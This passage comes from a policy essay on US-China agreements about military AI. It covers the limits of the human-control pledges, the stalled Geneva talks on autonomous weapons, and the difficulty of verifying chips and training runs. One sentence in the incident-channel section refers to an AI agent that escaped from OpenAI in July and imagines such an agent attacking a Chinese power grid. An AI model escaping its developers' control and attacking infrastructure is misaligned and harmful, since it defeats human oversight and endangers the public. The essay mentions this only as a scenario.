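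The agreement was a political statement rather than a treaty, with no inspection rights and no penalty for breaking it. It covered the decision to launch but not the software used to warn leaders of an attack. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system would still be making the decision. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, warns that AI can create new dangers even if neither country fully hands control of its nuclear weapons to machines.

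Neither government gave up anything it was known to want. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar promises in 2022. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) urged Trump and Xi to bring in other nuclear powers and to work out how to implement and verify the agreement. Those details would be a better test of both governments than the statement.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

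By September 2026, US-China talks on AI had moved from diplomats to officials who mainly negotiate tariffs. That month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry said the countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade talks.

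Xi visited Washington later that month, and both governments published what they had agreed. In the two texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they promised a dialogue on risks and benefits, another meeting in or by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

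These texts require the governments to talk, but they do not limit any weapon or model. The incident channel could still prevent a war. If an AI agent escaped from an American company, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing might believe it if earlier warnings through the channel had been honest.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in several ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A general who ordered an offensive and then let drones choose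 every target would break the first rule but not the second.

The Chinese account was vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, a report from the state news agency Xinhua, Xiong (2026) wrote that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions or the AI meeting that both governments had promised for November. Without a common text, neither government could easily show that the other had broken the agreement.

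The United States meanwhile kept up pressure on China's AI industry. A new American rule tightening China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the leaders met, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between that and the agreement, and there is none if the agreement covers only human control. But a Chinese official who thinks the United States wants to keep China weak would have found little reassurance in Shenzhen.

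American officials have their own reasons for doubt. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, told Reuters that Beijing's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said China had learned to keep its side of a promise "step by step" rather than all at once. A government exploiting the talks would behave this way, but so would one afraid of giving something up and getting nothing back. Both men were talking about the whole relationship between the United States and China, in which trade matters more than AI.

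### Two years to "elaborate"

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a United Nations conference in Geneva decided what to do about autonomous weapons. It met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on rules for these weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

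About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the talks. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. At about two in the morning, under the draft, countries would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening earlier drafts.

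Under the consensus rule, Russia could have negotiated for two years and then vetoed the result. A government that feared only that others would cheat could have used that time to demand inspections. Russia's refusal even to negotiate suggests that it did not want the rules, perhaps because it is fighting a war in which drones matter a great deal.

Supporters of a ban can get around a veto, however, by taking their draft to another forum. They did so with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The American position is harder to interpret than Russia's, because a government might oppose binding rules to keep its freedom to act or because it thinks nobody could verify compliance.

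In 2018 China told the same forum that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them narrowly. The definition covered only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that can learn beyond what their makers expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, so the ban would not affect most military drones.

A treaty without the main military powers might still create a stigma against the weapons it bans, but fear can overcome that stigma. Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had all given up landmines, although Russia never did. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, all five decided to leave the landmine treaty, citing the Russian threat.

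| Agreement | What it promises | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **US–China statement, November 2024** | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No inspections, and no limits on AI in warning systems |
| **US–China texts, September 2026** | An AI dialogue, an incident channel and a memorandum on military crises | Communication, but no limits on AI |
| **Trump–Xi meeting, November 2026** | In Bessent's account, human involvement in major military operations | Unclear, as the Chinese account does not mention military decisions |
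| **Geneva decision, November 2026** | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 | More talks, in which any country can block the result |

None of these agreements requires a government to give up a weapon or let anyone inspect one. They therefore cannot show how the United States or China would respond to real restraint by the other.

### When inspection reveals too much

Verification could make restraint safer for a state that would hold back if it trusted its rival. But inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may also learn how to defeat that state. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off can prevent agreements even when both sides would prefer not to arm.

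For example, to prove that no AI can launch its nuclear missiles, China would have to show American experts how orders travel from its leaders to its launch crews. The same knowledge could help the United States block those orders in a war. China might therefore refuse even if it only wanted to be safe, and the United States might take the refusal as evidence of guilt.

States have good reason to worry that weapons inspectors will spy on them. In January 1999 American officials admitted that US spies had worked under cover on the United Nations teams inspecting Iraq's weapons. Iraq had been accusing the inspectors of spying for years. The accusation was accurate, but it was also useful to Iraq, which was hiding information from the inspectors.

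The trust dilemma can show how much secrecy a state can lose and still prefer restraint. When each side was 80 per cent confident of the other's restraint, restraint was worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. But if restraint means admitting inspectors, and the secrets they learn reduce its value by 0.5, it is worth only 2.7 and the state will race. Lighter inspections that raise confidence to just 70 per cent can still make restraint the better choice, but only if the lost secrets reduce its value by less than 0.1.

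Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance while revealing less. Under a 1987 treaty that banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived near a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out through the gates, but did not tour the production lines. This worked because a missile is large and has to leave the factory before anyone can deploy it. Watching the gates would not work for an AI model, because a company can send it out of a building over a cable.

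### What inspectors could check

| | What inspectors could learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | How many advanced chips the known factories make and where buyers install them | Smuggled chips, and computing power that a country rents abroad |
| **Data centres** | Their location, size and power use | Whether they are training a weapon's software or running a shop |
| **Weapons tests** | A drone's range, payload and numbers, and whether it keeps attacking when its radio link fails | New software that its owner installs after the test |
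| **Software** | What one copy does on the day they examine it | Other copies, and later changes |
| **Model capability** | How a model performs on the tests they give it | Models they do not know about, and abilities their tests do not reveal |

Chips are the most promising place to start, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and each chip is a physical object. But a count of the chips in China would leave out those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The American rules of November 2026 were also meant to restrict these rentals.

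Even if inspectors knew where every chip was, they would still have to find out what it was being used for. The Nvidia H200, the most advanced chip that Bessent says China may buy, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Training a model that needs 10^26 operations would therefore take 30,000 H200s about three months. A group of data centres with 300,000 of them could finish in under ten days and return to ordinary work before the next monthly inspection.

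The amount of computing used to train a model is also an imperfect guide to what it can do. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A treaty with the same threshold would miss a model that reached similar abilities with less computing.

A lower threshold would cover more models at first, but better training methods would soon weaken it. If the computing needed to train a given model halved each year, after three years a limit of 10^25 operations would allow models that had once needed 8 × 10^25. The treaty's limit would have to keep falling, and would eventually cover ordinary companies and universities.

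In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a way to check a training run without seeing the model. Chips would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it on computers that both sides trusted and check that the results matched the fingerprints. The fingerprints alone would not reveal how the model works. The method depends on inspectors knowing about all the important chips and on nobody having tampered with them.

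Counting chips would also do little about autonomous weapons. The software that guides a small drone needs far less computing than a frontier model, and an army could train it on a few uncounted chips. A small software change may be enough to let a drone fire without its operator's approval. Inspectors could confirm how many drones a country had, but they would have to take its word for how it meant to use them.

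### Smaller steps

Because strict verification is difficult, many experts recommend confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other without limiting what they can build. Lonergan thinks the September agreements are closer to these measures than to arms control. They would not change the balance of AI power, but they could reduce the risk of accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union reached a firmer agreement of this kind in 1972, when they told their navies to stop making mock attacks on each other's ships and arranged to review incidents every year.

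The proposals for AI differ mainly in how much they would require of the armed forces. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want regular meetings on a narrow list of risks. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, from September 2026, deals more directly with weapons and gives an American and a Chinese view of steps the countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) suggested marking autonomous vehicles so that other forces can recognise them, and banning uncrewed nuclear-armed craft. Such a ban would require a real concession from Russia, which is developing an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called Poseidon.

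Other proposals start with less military problems. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, thinks the best opportunity for cooperation is in stopping criminals and terrorists from misusing AI. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that the two countries can work together to contain AI-enabled cyberattacks without trusting each other or slowing their AI development. These proposals are realistic because they threaten neither country's military plans, but for the same reason they would do little to stop an arms race.

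Godek and Elmgren model their dialogue partly on a 1998 agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Its record is mixed. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after the US House Speaker visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until April 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Communication stopped when the two countries most needed it, so an AI incident channel would be more useful if both sides used it for minor problems first.

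### Would the cheat win?

Critics of arms control fear that an honest country would obey a limit while its rival secretly broke it. This happened with biological weapons. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no system of inspections, and it then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

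The case supports the critics, but it also shows how states can go on fearing each other under an agreement that nobody can check. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found them abandoned. Inspections in the 1970s might have removed that excuse, though they would not have stopped a Soviet leadership that wanted the weapons for their own sake.

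How much a country would gain by cheating depends on the agreement. A country that ignored the incident channel would gain little, because its rival would have given up nothing. But if the two had agreed to limit training, a country that secretly trained a model in ten days might gain a large advantage before the other noticed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, argues that talks on AI need mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. That is sound advice when cheating brings little or is easy to detect, but self-interest will not keep countries to a deal in which one undetected violation could decide the contest.

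Washington and Beijing could learn more about each other from a limited step that carried some military risk. Under an agreement reached in Stockholm in 1986, NATO and Soviet-bloc countries announced their large military exercises in advance and let the other side's observers attend. The United States could offer to admit Chinese observers to a drone exercise in the Pacific and ask for the same in return. The observers would see how many drones took part, how far they flew and whether the exercise was practice for defending a coast or attacking one, but they would not see any code. A government might refuse because it feared spying or because it had hostile plans, but one preparing a surprise attack would have the most to lose by accepting.
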